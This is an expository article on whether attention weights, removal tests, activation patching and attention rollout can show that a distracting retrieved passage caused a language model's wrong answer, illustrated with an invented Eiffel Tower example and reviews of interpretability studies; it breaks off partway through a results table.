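# Attention weights and causal interventions as evidence of what distracts a language model

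## What it means for a passage to cause a wrong answer

A language model is a neural network that continues a text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its unaided answers come from the numbers it learned in training, which researchers call its parametric memory. That memory covers rare facts poorly and goes out of date, so many question-answering systems add a search step. A program called a retriever fetches a few passages from a document collection, and the system puts them in the prompt with the question before the model answers. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

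A gold passage contains the correct answer. A distractor is a passage or sentence that does not support the correct answer and may pull the model towards a wrong one. Retrievers select text that resembles the question, so the wrong passages they return tend to be plausible. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) found that putting a strongly distracting passage beside the gold one lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points across seven models. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical example. Asked who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*, Llama-2-13B answered correctly with no passage, but incorrectly when the prompt included a passage about an actor called Jason who had played a different character.

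Anyone who can run a model on their own machine can look inside it for the cause of a wrong answer. A common first step is to draw an attention map, which shows how heavily the model weighted each earlier part of the prompt as it produced its answer. Heavy weight on an irrelevant passage suggests that the passage caused the error, but whether it did depends on what an attention weight measures and on what it means for a passage to cause an error.

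### What a head reads and what it writes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Each token has its own stream, which carries the results of earlier layers to later ones without processing them.

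Most of a layer's machinery works on one token at a time. Attention heads are the exception, because they move information between tokens, and a layer has many of them working in parallel. To update the token at position *i*, a head computes a query vector from that token's residual stream and a key vector from the stream of every token up to and including *i*. (Later tokens are out of reach.) The dot product of the query with each key, divided by a constant, gives each token a score. A function called the softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, which leaves positive shares that add up to 1. These shares are the attention weights. The head also computes a value vector from each token, which is the content that the token has to offer. Its output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

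```
output_i = a_i1·v_1 + a_i2·v_2 + ... + a_ii·v_i
```

Here a_ij is the weight that position *i* gives to token *j*, and v_j is token *j*'s value vector, converted to the form the head adds to the residual stream.

An attention map shows the attention weights *a* but not the value vectors *v*. Elhage and colleagues stress that which tokens a head reads from is completely separable from what information it moves. A token with a weight of 0.40 can therefore contribute almost nothing to the answer if its value vector has no bearing on it, while a token with a weight of 0.05 can matter a great deal. A head's weights must also add up to 1 even when the prompt contains nothing useful to it, and a large share often goes to the first token, a pattern called an attention sink.

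After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the last prompt token, the answer position, into one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because everything in the stream got there by addition, a logit can be split into a direct contribution from each component, and a head's contribution can be split further by the token it read from. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this. Each of those smaller pieces is the attention weight on a token multiplied by the effect of that token's value vector on the logit. This effect can be negative, so a head can put heavy weight on a token and thereby make the corresponding answer less likely.

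For a question with one correct and one tempting wrong answer, the useful measure is the margin, which is the logit of the wrong answer minus the logit of the correct one. It is positive when the model gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one.

### One map, two explanations

The following example is fictional, numbers included. A user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened to the public, and the system places three passages before the question. P1 gives the right date, 1889. P2 is about Tokyo Tower, modelled on the Eiffel Tower, which opened in 1958. P3 concerns something unrelated. The model answers 1958, with a margin of +0.8. (To keep the arithmetic simple, each year counts as a single token.)

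Attention from the answer position, averaged over heads and layers and summed over each passage, is 0.30 on the first token, 0.15 on P1, 0.40 on P2, 0.05 on P3 and 0.10 on the question. P2 has the largest share and contains the date that the model gave. This suggests that P2 caused the wrong answer but doesn't establish it.

Suppose someone deletes P2 and runs the model again. In case A, the margin drops to −3.2 and the answer becomes 1889. In case B, the model had already learned the false date, 1958, in training, so deleting P2 moves the margin only to +0.7 and the answer is still 1958.

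| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to P2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Margin with P2 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Margin without P2 | −3.2 | +0.7 |
| Answer without P2 | 1889 | 1958 |
| Chance of 1958, counting only the two dates | 69%, then 4% | 69%, then 67% |

The map is the same in both cases, so nothing in it could tell an investigator which case this is.

Errors that would have happened without the distractor, as in Case B, are common. In the experiment by Amiraz and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B got 19.4% of the questions wrong with only the gold passage in the prompt, and 26.1% wrong with a strong distractor added. If the distractor never corrected an answer that the model would otherwise have got wrong, only about a quarter of the errors made with a distractor present depended on it. The true share could be higher, because the distractor may have corrected some answers, which would offset some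 of the errors it caused. Still, an investigator who blamed the distractor for every error made with one present would probably be wrong more often than right.

### Three things that "P2 distracted the model" can mean

Someone who points at the 0.40 and blames P2 could be making any of these claims:

- The attention claim: the model attended to P2.
- The dependence claim: the answer would have been different without P2.
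- The route claim: P2 acted on the answer through a particular internal path, for instance a head that copied "1958" from P2 to the answer position.

The attention claim is easy to check. Once we choose how to sum and average the weights, a single run is enough, and the claim is true in both case A and case B. Problems arise when people treat it as equivalent to one of the other claims.

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) gave a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, simple arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant sentences. The model attended far more to the padding in the problems it got wrong than in those it got right, and they conclude that it often relies on distractors. They do allow that a model may sometimes attend to a distractor in order to identify and disregard it. A problem that the model finds hard for unrelated reasons could also lead both to an error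 and to more attention to the padding, in which case the attention would not have caused the error. The same paper has much better evidence that distractors cause errors, from a test that does not involve attention. On MultihopRAG, a set of questions that draw on several documents, this model's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 29.0% when Lee and colleagues added distractors written for each question. That comparison supports the dependence claim for distractors as a group, though not for any single question, and it does not show whether attention to the distractors caused the errors.

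### The answer without the passage

The dependence claim is a causal claim in the sense that David Lewis defined in 1973. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains, when two distinct events both occurred, the later one causally depends on the earlier if and only if it would not have occurred without the earlier. Lewis later added a version for chance events, which requires only that the effect would have been much less likely without the cause. That version suits language models, which produce probabilities and often sample their answers from them. In case A the wrong answer depends on P2 by either definition. In case B it does not, because a fall from 69% to 67% does not make the answer "much less likely".

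Testing this claim requires a second run with P2 removed and everything else unchanged, but not access to the model's internals. If a commercial model's interface reports probabilities for candidate answers, we can compute the change in margin. Without those probabilities, we can still see whether the answer flips.

"Without P2" could mean deleting the passage or replacing it with a neutral one, and the two can give different results. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model told to answer only from the context scored about six points lower with ordinary retrieved passages than with no passages, which might suggest that the retrieved text hurt its performance. When given three true, off-topic passages instead, the model declined to answer every time and so scored zero out of 147. The runs with no passages had to use a different instruction, so the comparison is not a clean one. In the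 running example, "without P2" means deleting P2 and leaving P1, P3, the question and the instructions unchanged.

Case B is harder. The error does not depend on P2, but that may not mean P2 did nothing. Ferrando and colleagues state the usual rule for removal tests, which is that a token has no influence if the output stays the same without it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this inference systematically misses causes that have a backup. He uses a standard example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if only one of them throws, so the rule implies that neither throw was a cause, which can't be right. Lewis held that dependence is enough for causation but that causation can exist without it.

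P2 and the false memory could be like the two rocks. P2 may produce the error by itself, as it does in case A, with the memory producing it only when P2 is removed. Or the memory may produce the error by itself even when P2 is present. The +0.7 is compatible with both. It isn't known how often real models behave like this. Mueller acknowledges that several causes of one output usually add up, so that removing any one of them has a measurable effect, and that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous redundant causes in a large language model when he wrote. There were already documented examples of the related case, in which a backup component takes over only once a researcher disables the main one.

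In Lewis's later theory, causation depends on whether changes in *how* the cause happens would change how the effect happens. To apply this, an investigator could keep P2 but change its date to 1964. If the model then answers 1964, its answer depends on P2, even if the model also has the false memory. If it still answers 1958, the answer probably comes from the memory, although the test isn't quite fair because the altered P2 has to override a memory that the original P2 matched.

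The plain removal test is enough for an investigator who only wants to fix this one answer, because it shows that filtering out P2 won't help in case B. It is less adequate for one who plans to correct the model's false memory, because P2 might then produce the error alone, which would turn case B into case A.

### The path the passage took

In case A, where the answer does depend on P2, the margin moved by 4.0. P2 could have produced that change through more than one path inside the model. Heads at the answer position may have read "1958" directly from P2's tokens, in which case the 0.40 on P2 marks the path. The question comes after the passages in the prompt, so heads in the lower layers can also copy information from P2 into the residual streams of the question's tokens, and heads at the answer position can read it from there. On the attention map, that second step would appear as part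 of the 0.10 on the question.

To support a route claim, a researcher has to intervene inside the model. In activation patching, for example, the researcher runs the prompt with P2 in it but forces one component to output what it output in the run without P2. If this lowered the margin from +0.8 to −1.2, that component would account for about half of P2's effect. Mueller, following the statistical literature on mediation, calls the effect through that component an indirect effect. Unlike the removal test, patching requires the model's weights and the ability to change its computation midway.

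Showing that P2 changes the output of some head, and that the head's output changes the answer, does not establish that P2 changed the answer through that head. Mueller gives a counterexample, which he credits to the philosopher Ned Hall, of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. He ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, but he did not survive because of the boulder, since he would have been fine without it. Similarly, in case B, P2 could feed a head that promotes 1958 while also triggering another component that cancels most of that head's effect. Both causal links would then hold even though P2 barely changes the margin.

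Links do chain together safely when the middle component is a bottleneck that all of the influence has to pass through. Mueller sees no reason to expect single heads or neurons to be such bottlenecks. The entire residual stream at a given layer is one, but it is too coarse to be much use, because if we learned that P2's influence passed through the stream, we still wouldn't know which head carried it.

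## Reading an attention map of a retrieval prompt

The 0.40 on P2 in the Eiffel Tower example summarizes a very large table of attention weights. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it computes 1,024 weights for every pair of an attending token and a token it can attend to. A 1,000-token prompt contains about half a million such pairs. Whoever draws the map has to choose which attending tokens and heads to include and how to combine the weights on each passage's tokens. These choices can change which passage gets the most weight.

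Luo, Cao and Luo (2025), in *AttnComp*, describe a method that uses attention to trim retrieved text before the model answers. For one head, they score a passage like this:

```
s(P) = (1/|R|) · Σ_{i in R} Σ_{j in P} a_ij
```

R is the set of reading tokens and P is the set of tokens in the passage. The inner sum adds up the attention weights from one reading token to the passage, and the outer sum averages these totals over the reading tokens. Averaging s(P) over a set of heads then gives one number per passage.

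### Which tokens read, and through which heads

An attention map drawn only from the answer position can miss most of a distractor's influence when that influence reaches the answer position indirectly, through the question's tokens.

Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, found this pattern in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. They took questions that could be answered from one image and added up to five irrelevant images. Attention from the answer position changed little. The share going to images, averaged over layers, rose only from 3.6% to 5.1%, and the whole increase was in the first four layers. Attention from the question's tokens changed much more. With one distractor, the relevant image got between 0.57 and 0.66 of their attention to images, depending on the benchmark, and with five it got between 0.23 and 0.39. When Huynh and colleagues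 blocked attention from the answer position to the distractors in the middle layers, they corrected 3% of the errors that the distractors had caused. Blocking it from all text tokens corrected 47%.

The choice of heads matters as much. Luo and colleagues gave three models long articles in which annotators had marked the sentences that support the answer. In all three, certain heads in the middle layers put noticeably more weight on those sentences, while heads in the lower and upper layers were less focused. An average over every head buries such specialists: if one head out of 1,024 gives P2 a weight of 0.9 and the rest ignore it, the average is below 0.001. Picking heads by hand has its own danger, since an investigator can always find a few that point at the suspected passage. Luo and colleagues guarded against this by choosing their heads on one dataset and using them on others. (Some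 other methods learn a weight for each head.)

### Length, order and an even spread

Suppose that P1 and P3 are 50 tokens long and P2 is 200. The attention from the example then looks like this:

| | P1 (right date) | P2 (distractor) | P3 (unrelated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| Summed attention | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Attention per token | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Share of attention to passages | 25% | 67% | 8% |
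| Share under an even spread | 17% | 67% | 17% |

P2 has the largest sum, but P1 has the most attention per token. The sum measures how much of the heads' attention went to P2, which is relevant because a head adds up what it reads from every token. It is a poor guide to whether anything in P2 attracted the heads, since a long passage gets a large sum even from a head that attends to all tokens equally. Here P2 got exactly the share its length would give it, while P1, the passage with the right date, got more than its share.

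Comparing attention with an even spread can also change how a result sounds. With one relevant image and five distractors, an even split would give each image 0.17 of the attention. In the study by Huynh and colleagues, the question's tokens gave the relevant image 0.23 to 0.39, more than an even share, but the five distractors together still received well over half. These numbers could be reported as the model finding the right image or as the model attending mostly to the wrong ones.

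Correcting for order is harder, because no simple formula gives the weight a passage would get from its position alone. Luo and colleagues noticed that ranking documents by an unmodified model's attention gave different results depending on the order of the documents. They therefore shuffled the documents three times and trusted only those that the method kept every time. Someone diagnosing a single error can do the same by swapping P1 and P2 and drawing the map again. The swap may also change the answer, because position affects accuracy too. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, placed the two documents needed to answer a question among 16 others. Qwen2.5-14B answered 35.7% of the questions correctly when both documents were among the first six, and about 28% when both were in the middle six or the last six.

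### Tokens that draw weight whatever they say

The first token of the prompt got 0.30 in the example, more than P1 and P3 combined. It is normal for the first token to get a large weight. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token gets the largest weight in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models. The survey defines a sink as a token that gets a large share of attention but carries little information. One common test adds up the attention a token receives from all positions and counts it as a sink if the total exceeds some large multiple, such as 1,000, of the average token's total.

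If sinks take up the weight that a head doesn't need elsewhere, the weight on the first token might show when the head has nothing useful to attend to. Luo and colleagues tested this with questions from two datasets. They paired each question with four sets of 20 documents: those the retriever ranked 1 to 20, 41 to 60 and 81 to 100, and 20 picked at random from Wikipedia. In 16 heads from layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's weight stayed fairly stable across the three retrieved sets and rose sharply with the random documents.

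So the signal picks up context unrelated to the question, but it seems much less sensitive to the kind of passage that usually distracts a model. Documents ranked 81 to 100 rarely help much, yet they changed the signal very little. Luo and colleagues also found that when every document was irrelevant, an unmodified model still gave some of them high attention. They had to train an extra attention layer on labelled examples before that layer's weights could reliably separate useful documents from useless ones.

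Sinks distort a map because the first token's share varies from prompt to prompt. A passage's share can therefore change between two prompts even if the heads divide their attention among the passages in the same proportions. Some investigators drop the first token and rescale the rest, which raises P2's share from 0.40 to 0.57. This is reasonable if they report it and do it for every prompt they compare.

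Sinks can also occur inside a passage, because they include strong delimiters and words with little meaning, according to Su and colleagues. In *When RAG Hurts*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that the three retrieved tokens that vision-language models attended to most were mostly function words, digits and irrelevant terms. It therefore helps to check which of P2's tokens receive the 0.40. Weight on "1958" would be more suspicious than weight on a full stop, but the difference would not be conclusive, because the residual stream at a full stop can carry information from the sentence before it.

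### Weight times value

Even a map with every correction applied leaves out the value vectors, and taking them into account can rank the passages quite differently. Take a single head at the answer position whose weights happen to match the example. Its direct contribution to the margin might break down as follows (the numbers are again invented, and leave aside the rescaling that models apply just before they compute logits):

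| Read from | Weight | Effect on the margin per unit of weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.30 | +0.1 | +0.03 |
| P1 | 0.15 | −1.0 | −0.15 |
| P2 | 0.40 | +0.5 | +0.20 |
| P3 | 0.05 | +6.0 | +0.30 |
| Question | 0.10 | +0.2 | +0.02 |
| Total | 1.00 | | +0.40 |

P3 is the least attended passage, but it contributes most to the wrong answer. The first token receives six times as much attention as P3 and has a tenth of its effect. P1 shifts the model away from the wrong answer and towards 1889. Attention weights can't show the direction of an effect because they are never negative.

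Although P3 is an unrelated passage, it could promote 1958 because it comes after P2 in the prompt. Heads in earlier layers can copy the date from P2 into the residual streams of P3's tokens, where this head picks it up. The +0.30 would then be measured at P3's positions even though the date came from P2, and deleting P3 might not change the answer at all. Multiplying the attention weight by the value vector shows more accurately what this head did, but not where the information came from.

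Yu and Ha (2026), in *Warranted Attention*, added a learned gate that scales each weighted value by a factor between 0.05 and 1, and trained it only on the final task, not on which passages were useful. When the task was to pick out the passages that support an answer, the gates averaged 0.89 for supporting passages and about 0.5 for distractors, so they reduced contributions that the attention weights had let through. The gates helped only slightly, as the model chose an unsupporting passage 22.2% of the time with them and 22.7% without them.

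A simpler correction is to measure the length of the weighted vector. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) calls this norm-based analysis. It replaces the weight α with ‖αf(x)‖, where f(x) is the value vector after the head's output transformation. A sink with a weight of 0.30 and a vector of length 0.1 scores 0.03, while a token with a weight of 0.05 and a vector of length 20 scores 1.0. This gives many sinks low scores. But length doesn't capture direction, so a vector that raises the logit of 1958 scores the same as an equally long one that lowers it or affects neither date. For a question about a particular wrong answer, the signed contribution in the table is the better measure, and it takes only a little more computation.

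### Following attention through the layers

Attention rollout tries to trace the second-hand routes that a map of single layers misses. As *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) sets out, the method averages the heads in each layer into one matrix A, mixes in the identity matrix I to stand for the residual stream, and multiplies the results:

```
Ã_l = 0.5·A_l + 0.5·I
rollout = Ã_L · ... · Ã_2 · Ã_1
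```

In a hypothetical two-layer model, a question token attends to P2 with weight 0.60 in the first layer, and the answer position attends to that question token with weight 0.50 in the second. No other position attends to P2. An ordinary attention map from the answer position shows zero for P2 in both layers. Rollout halves the two weights to account for the residual stream and multiplies them, which gives 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075.

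The same paper proposes attention flow as an alternative. This method treats the layers as a network of pipes whose capacities are the attention weights, and finds the largest flow from each input token to the position of interest. The computation required grows with the fourth power of the prompt's length, compared with the square for rollout, so attention flow is impractical for retrieval prompts of any substantial length.

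Rollout recovers indirect routes, but it uses only the attention weights and ignores the value vectors and the layers' other computations. It also assumes that half of every token's vector comes from the residual stream, whatever the real proportion is. It gives P2 the same score whether the question is why the model favoured 1958 or why it didn't favour 1889. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which applies rollout to regression models, specifies that "information flow" means flow in the rollout matrix, not the actual evolution of the model's hidden states.

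Rollout has also done badly in a direct test. *AtMan* (2023) adapted it to models that generate text and compared it with a method that perturbs attention and records how the output changes. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, rollout reached a mean average precision of 23.1 at locating the relevant text, compared with 73.7 for the perturbation method. The gap may overstate the perturbation method's advantage, because its developers ran the test and rollout was designed for a different kind of model. Still, a gap that wide gives little reason to prefer rollout when a perturbation test is practical.

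### Comparing wrong answers with right ones

Studies of distraction often compare a model's average attention on questions it gets wrong with its average attention on questions it gets right, and rarely rely on a single map. Lee and colleagues made this comparison with padded arithmetic problems, one of which asks for a count of a cat and a dog and adds a sentence about the probability that the animals have certain weights. They measured attention to the padding while the model was generating its answer, but they do not state which layers or heads they used, or whether they corrected for the length of the padding.

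Harder problems could produce both the errors and the extra attention to the padding. In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues found that as distractors became more similar to the question, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer reasoning, so both length and error rose with difficulty. One way to hold difficulty constant would be to sample many answers to the same problem and compare the right ones with the wrong ones.

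That comparison would still be open to reverse dependence. If the model wrongly treats the cat's weight as relevant early in its reasoning, the tokens that work out the consequences will attend to the sentence about the cat, and the map will show heavy attention that results from the error. Measuring at the last prompt token avoids this, because the model has not written anything yet. Some reverse dependence may remain, since the middle layers may already favour an answer, and heads in later layers may then attend to whatever text matches it.

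The model may also attend to a distractor in order to reject it, a possibility Lee and colleagues allow for. They interpret the longer reasoning in their similarity experiment as a sign that models were checking whether the distractors were relevant. If models check more often on hard problems and still fail many of them, wrong answers will show more attention to distractors even though that attention helped somewhat.

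Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, made a more careful comparison of this kind and then tested it. They gave ten models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where X is false and the right answer is yes. Models often answered no because they judged whether X was true. The distracting text here is a claim in the question rather than a retrieved passage, but the reasoning from attention to error is the same.

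Nguyen and Salim measured the share of the last prompt token's attention that fell on X, averaged over all heads and layers. This share was higher for wrong answers in all ten models, and the difference was significant in nine. In Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.022 for wrong answers and 0.016 for right ones. Because longer claims receive more attention, they fitted a regression for each model with the number of tokens in the claim as a second predictor. The difference remained significant in the same nine models, and in Llama-3.1-8B it barely changed.

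They then reduced the attention from the answer's tokens to the claim and checked whether accuracy improved. Accuracy rose clearly in one model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 73.9% to 82.4%, changed by about one percentage point or less in eight others, and fell in the last. The attention pattern held in nine models with a correction for length, but it predicted the effect of reducing that attention in only one. Nguyen and Salim did not stop the other prompt tokens from attending to the claim and passing its content on, so attention to the claim may still matter by that route. Even so, a remedy chosen from the maps would usually have made little difference to accuracy.

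### Comparing prompts with and without retrieved text

Zhao and colleagues compared vision-language models' attention maps for the same questions about pictures, with and without a good-quality retrieved passage. Adding the passage cut the last layer's attention to the image, averaged over heads, by 12.1% to 41.1%, depending on the model. They also report that the remaining image attention shifted from the relevant objects to the background. They call the two effects together "attention distraction" and argue that it explains why models sometimes answer a question correctly without the passage but incorrectly with it.

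Some fall in image attention is close to inevitable when retrieved text is added. Suppose the exponentiated scores in the softmax sum to 100, with 30 from the image's tokens, and the text adds 40. The image's share drops from 30% to 21%, a relative fall of 29%, although no image token's score has changed. Measuring how much of the fall comes from what the text says would require a comparison with neutral text of the same length. The fall also accompanied better answers overall. On OK-VQA, the benchmark on which Zhao and colleagues measured attention, all four models in the main experiment were more accurate with the text than without it. The attention maps with and without text looked much the same until they masked sink tokens in the image, which made the drift towards the background visible.

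Their remedy, MAD-RAG, makes two changes. The standard prompt puts the image first, then the question, then the text, so the question's tokens cannot read the text. MAD-RAG repeats the question after the text. It then replaces half of the second question's attention output with the output that the first question got from reading the image. On OK-VQA the accuracies (in %) were:

| Prompt | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
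|---|---|---|
| Image, question, text | 65.46 | 63.80 |
| Image, text, question | 68.17 | 61.92 |
| Image, question, text, question | 69.65 | 63.85 |
| The same, with attention mixing (MAD-RAG) | 70.22 | 64.91 |

For LLaVA, repeating the question accounted for 4.2 of the 4.8 points gained, without directly changing the attention weights. Repetition does alter attention indirectly, but it also lets the question's tokens incorporate the retrieved text for the first time, and that alone could explain the improvement. For Qwen, repetition made no difference and the mixing added about one point. This is better evidence that attention to the image matters, though the effect is small.

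Zhao and colleagues also report that MAD-RAG corrected 74.7% of the OK-VQA questions that LLaVA had answered correctly without the text and incorrectly with it. This shows that the model could still reach the right answer with the text present, but not that lost attention to the image had caused the errors. The questions were selected because the model got them wrong under one particular prompt, and almost any change to the prompt would correct some of them. MAD-RAG also failed on some questions that the model had answered correctly with the standard prompt. In many of those, the model had attended to the wrong part of the image from the start, so restoring its attention to the image brought the mistake back.

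Zhang and colleagues made a similar inference after telling models which two documents contained the answer. On one dataset, accuracy rose by 4.8 to 11.5 points when those documents were at the end of the prompt. Heat maps for Qwen2.5-7B showed attention per token moving towards the named documents, mostly in the deep layers, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models had been failing for lack of attention. But the instruction also cut the search from 18 documents to two, which, as they acknowledge, may have made it easier to combine the facts as well as to find them. The heat maps average 100 questions that the model answered correctly with the instruction, with priority given to questions it had got wrong without it. They therefore don't show whether attention moved just as much when the instruction failed.

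## What the debate over attention as explanation settled

Before retrieval prompts became common, researchers were already arguing over whether attention weights explain a model's output. In 2019 three papers tested the idea on small text classifiers and reached different conclusions. Their models differ so much from Llama or Qwen that the numbers don't transfer, but the tests still apply, as does much of the disagreement about what counts as an explanation.

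Most of these classifiers had a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, usually an LSTM (long short-term memory network). The LSTM reads the text word by word in both directions, carrying a running state as it goes. It produces one vector *h* per word, and each vector can hold information from any other word in the text. The attention layer gives each vector a weight and adds them up, and a final layer *f* turns the sum into a prediction:

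```
prediction = f(a_1·h_1 + a_2·h_2 + ... + a_T·h_T)
```

When a model has one layer and one head, its attention map is a single row of weights. There is no need to choose which heads to average or which tokens' attention to examine, so these models should be the easiest to explain with an attention map.

### Do heavily weighted words matter most?

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained models with attention to classify film reviews, news articles, tweets and hospital records, to answer questions about a text, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if attention weights accurately reflected why a model made its prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

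To check the agreement, they used two other measures. Leave-one-out deletes one word, reruns the model and records how much the output changes, which is the removal test from the Eiffel Tower example applied to single words. The gradient measures how fast the output changes with a small change in a word. They then compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. These are some of the averages:

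| Task | Attention and leave-one-out (LSTM) | Attention and gradient (LSTM) | Attention and gradient (no mixing between words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, negative | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Newsgroup posts, baseball | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Hospital records, diabetic patients | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Simple stories, two facts needed | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.84 |

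The CNN questions are the closest to a retrieval task because the model has to find an answer in a long text. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.16 means that attention and leave-one-out rank about 58% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

The last column comes from a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer. Attention agreed with the gradient much better there, and Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM caused the weaker agreement in the other model. The LSTM mixes information from the whole text into every vector, but the map shows each weight as if it belonged to a single word.

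A low tau could also be a side effect of the many unimportant words in a text, whose ranking is mostly noise. Jain and Wallace replied that noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, but those two measures agreed much better than either did with attention on nearly every dataset. They conceded that attention might still be right about the few most important words, which matters to someone diagnosing a retrieval error who only wants to know whether the top-ranked passage caused it.

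### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace tested whether predictions depend on attention weights by replacing the weights while keeping the word vectors that a trained model had produced. In one example, the model had scored a film review 0.01, or strongly negative, with heavy attention on the word "waste". They found other weights that emphasized "was" and gave the same score. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the score by a median of only 0.006.

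They also searched for what they call adversarial attention. For each text, an optimizer looked for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by at most 0.01 for classification or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical sets of weights to about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. The search often found weights with a divergence close to the maximum. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, probably because the model had to attend to the few words that revealed the diagnosis.

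For example, suppose the final layer would give three word vectors scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 2.1 if it saw each one alone. Any set of attention weights then produces a total between 1.9 and 2.1, because the total is a weighted average of the three scores. An LSTM that has spread the sense of "waste" over the whole review would produce vectors like these. If the scores were 6.0, 0 and 0, moving all the weight off the first word would reduce the total to 0, and the prediction would be lost.

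So changing the attention weight on a word can leave a prediction the same even when the prediction depends on that word. In the terms used for P2, leave-one-out tests a dependence claim about the word, while adversarial attention tests something closer to a route claim, about whether the prediction needed that particular attention pattern. Deleting "waste" from the review might still change a prediction that stayed the same under different weights.

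### Removing weights until the decision flips

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a weaker standard. They required attention to identify the important vectors at the attention layer, not the important words, even though those vectors could carry information from other parts of the input. Their models sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten classes. Some attended to individual words and others to whole sentences. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and recomputed the output.

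Serrano and Smith first tested one attention weight at a time. In the recurrent models that attended to sentences, removing the most heavily weighted sentence changed the decision in roughly 9% to 14% of documents, depending on the dataset, while removing a random sentence did so less often. The top-weighted sentence therefore tended to be more influential than average, but removing it usually left the decision unchanged. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence was often redundant, since a question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic. Similarly, if two retrieved passages both gave 1958 as the opening date, deleting the more heavily attended one might not change the answer.

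Next they removed weights cumulatively, from the largest down, until the decision flipped, and counted the removals. They repeated this in random order, in order of the gradient, and in order of the gradient multiplied by the weight. A good ranking should flip the decision after few removals. Attention usually needed fewer than the random order but more than the gradient order. In 10 of the 16 models with a recurrent or convolutional encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than attention for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, the documents where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1.

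Many decisions also stayed the same until most of the attention weights had been removed, especially in recurrent models that attended to hundreds of words. An explanation that points to hundreds of words is not much use, even if it is correct. In models with no encoder, where each vector depends on only one word, decisions changed after far fewer weights were removed, and ranking the weights by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's suspicion about the LSTM.

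Serrano and Smith warn that whether a decision flips is too coarse a measure for a language model, because with so many possible next words, almost any change might flip it. Measuring the margin between two candidate answers avoids this problem, since it captures a shift from +0.8 to +0.7 as well as a change of answer.

### Why an alternative does not refute the original

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but disputed the adversarial ones. They objected that the model would never have produced the substitute weights. Its attention layer was trained together with the rest of the network, but the search broke that link and chose new weights for each text separately. An average film review in this dataset has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights to match a single score, which made its success unsurprising.

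"Attention is not not Explanation" also argues, with the phrase "Existence does not Entail Exclusivity", that finding other weights that lead to the same score does not rule out the original weights as an explanation. The model did compute large weights for "waste", and these may have affected the score even if other weights would have produced the same one. But whether they did is the point in dispute. If almost any weights would have given 0.01, the prediction did not depend on the ones the model computed, and it is misleading to say that the model called the review negative *because* it attended to "waste".

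Wiegreffe and Pinter then proposed four tests on the binary classification tasks. First, they replaced learned attention with equal weights for every word and retrained the models. The F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on the news articles and from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records. They dropped the two news datasets, reasoning that attention can't explain the behaviour of a model that performs about as well without it. Next, they trained the same model eight times from different random starting values to see how much attention varies without any adversary. The weights came out much the same each time on short film reviews, but varied widely on records of patients without diabetes, which makes the alternatives that Jain and Wallace found for those records less impressive.

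The test that best supports attention is one in which they took the weights from a trained LSTM model and froze them into a simpler model that looks at each word separately. If the weights were arbitrary, they should have been useless there. The F1 scores were:

| Weights imposed on the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
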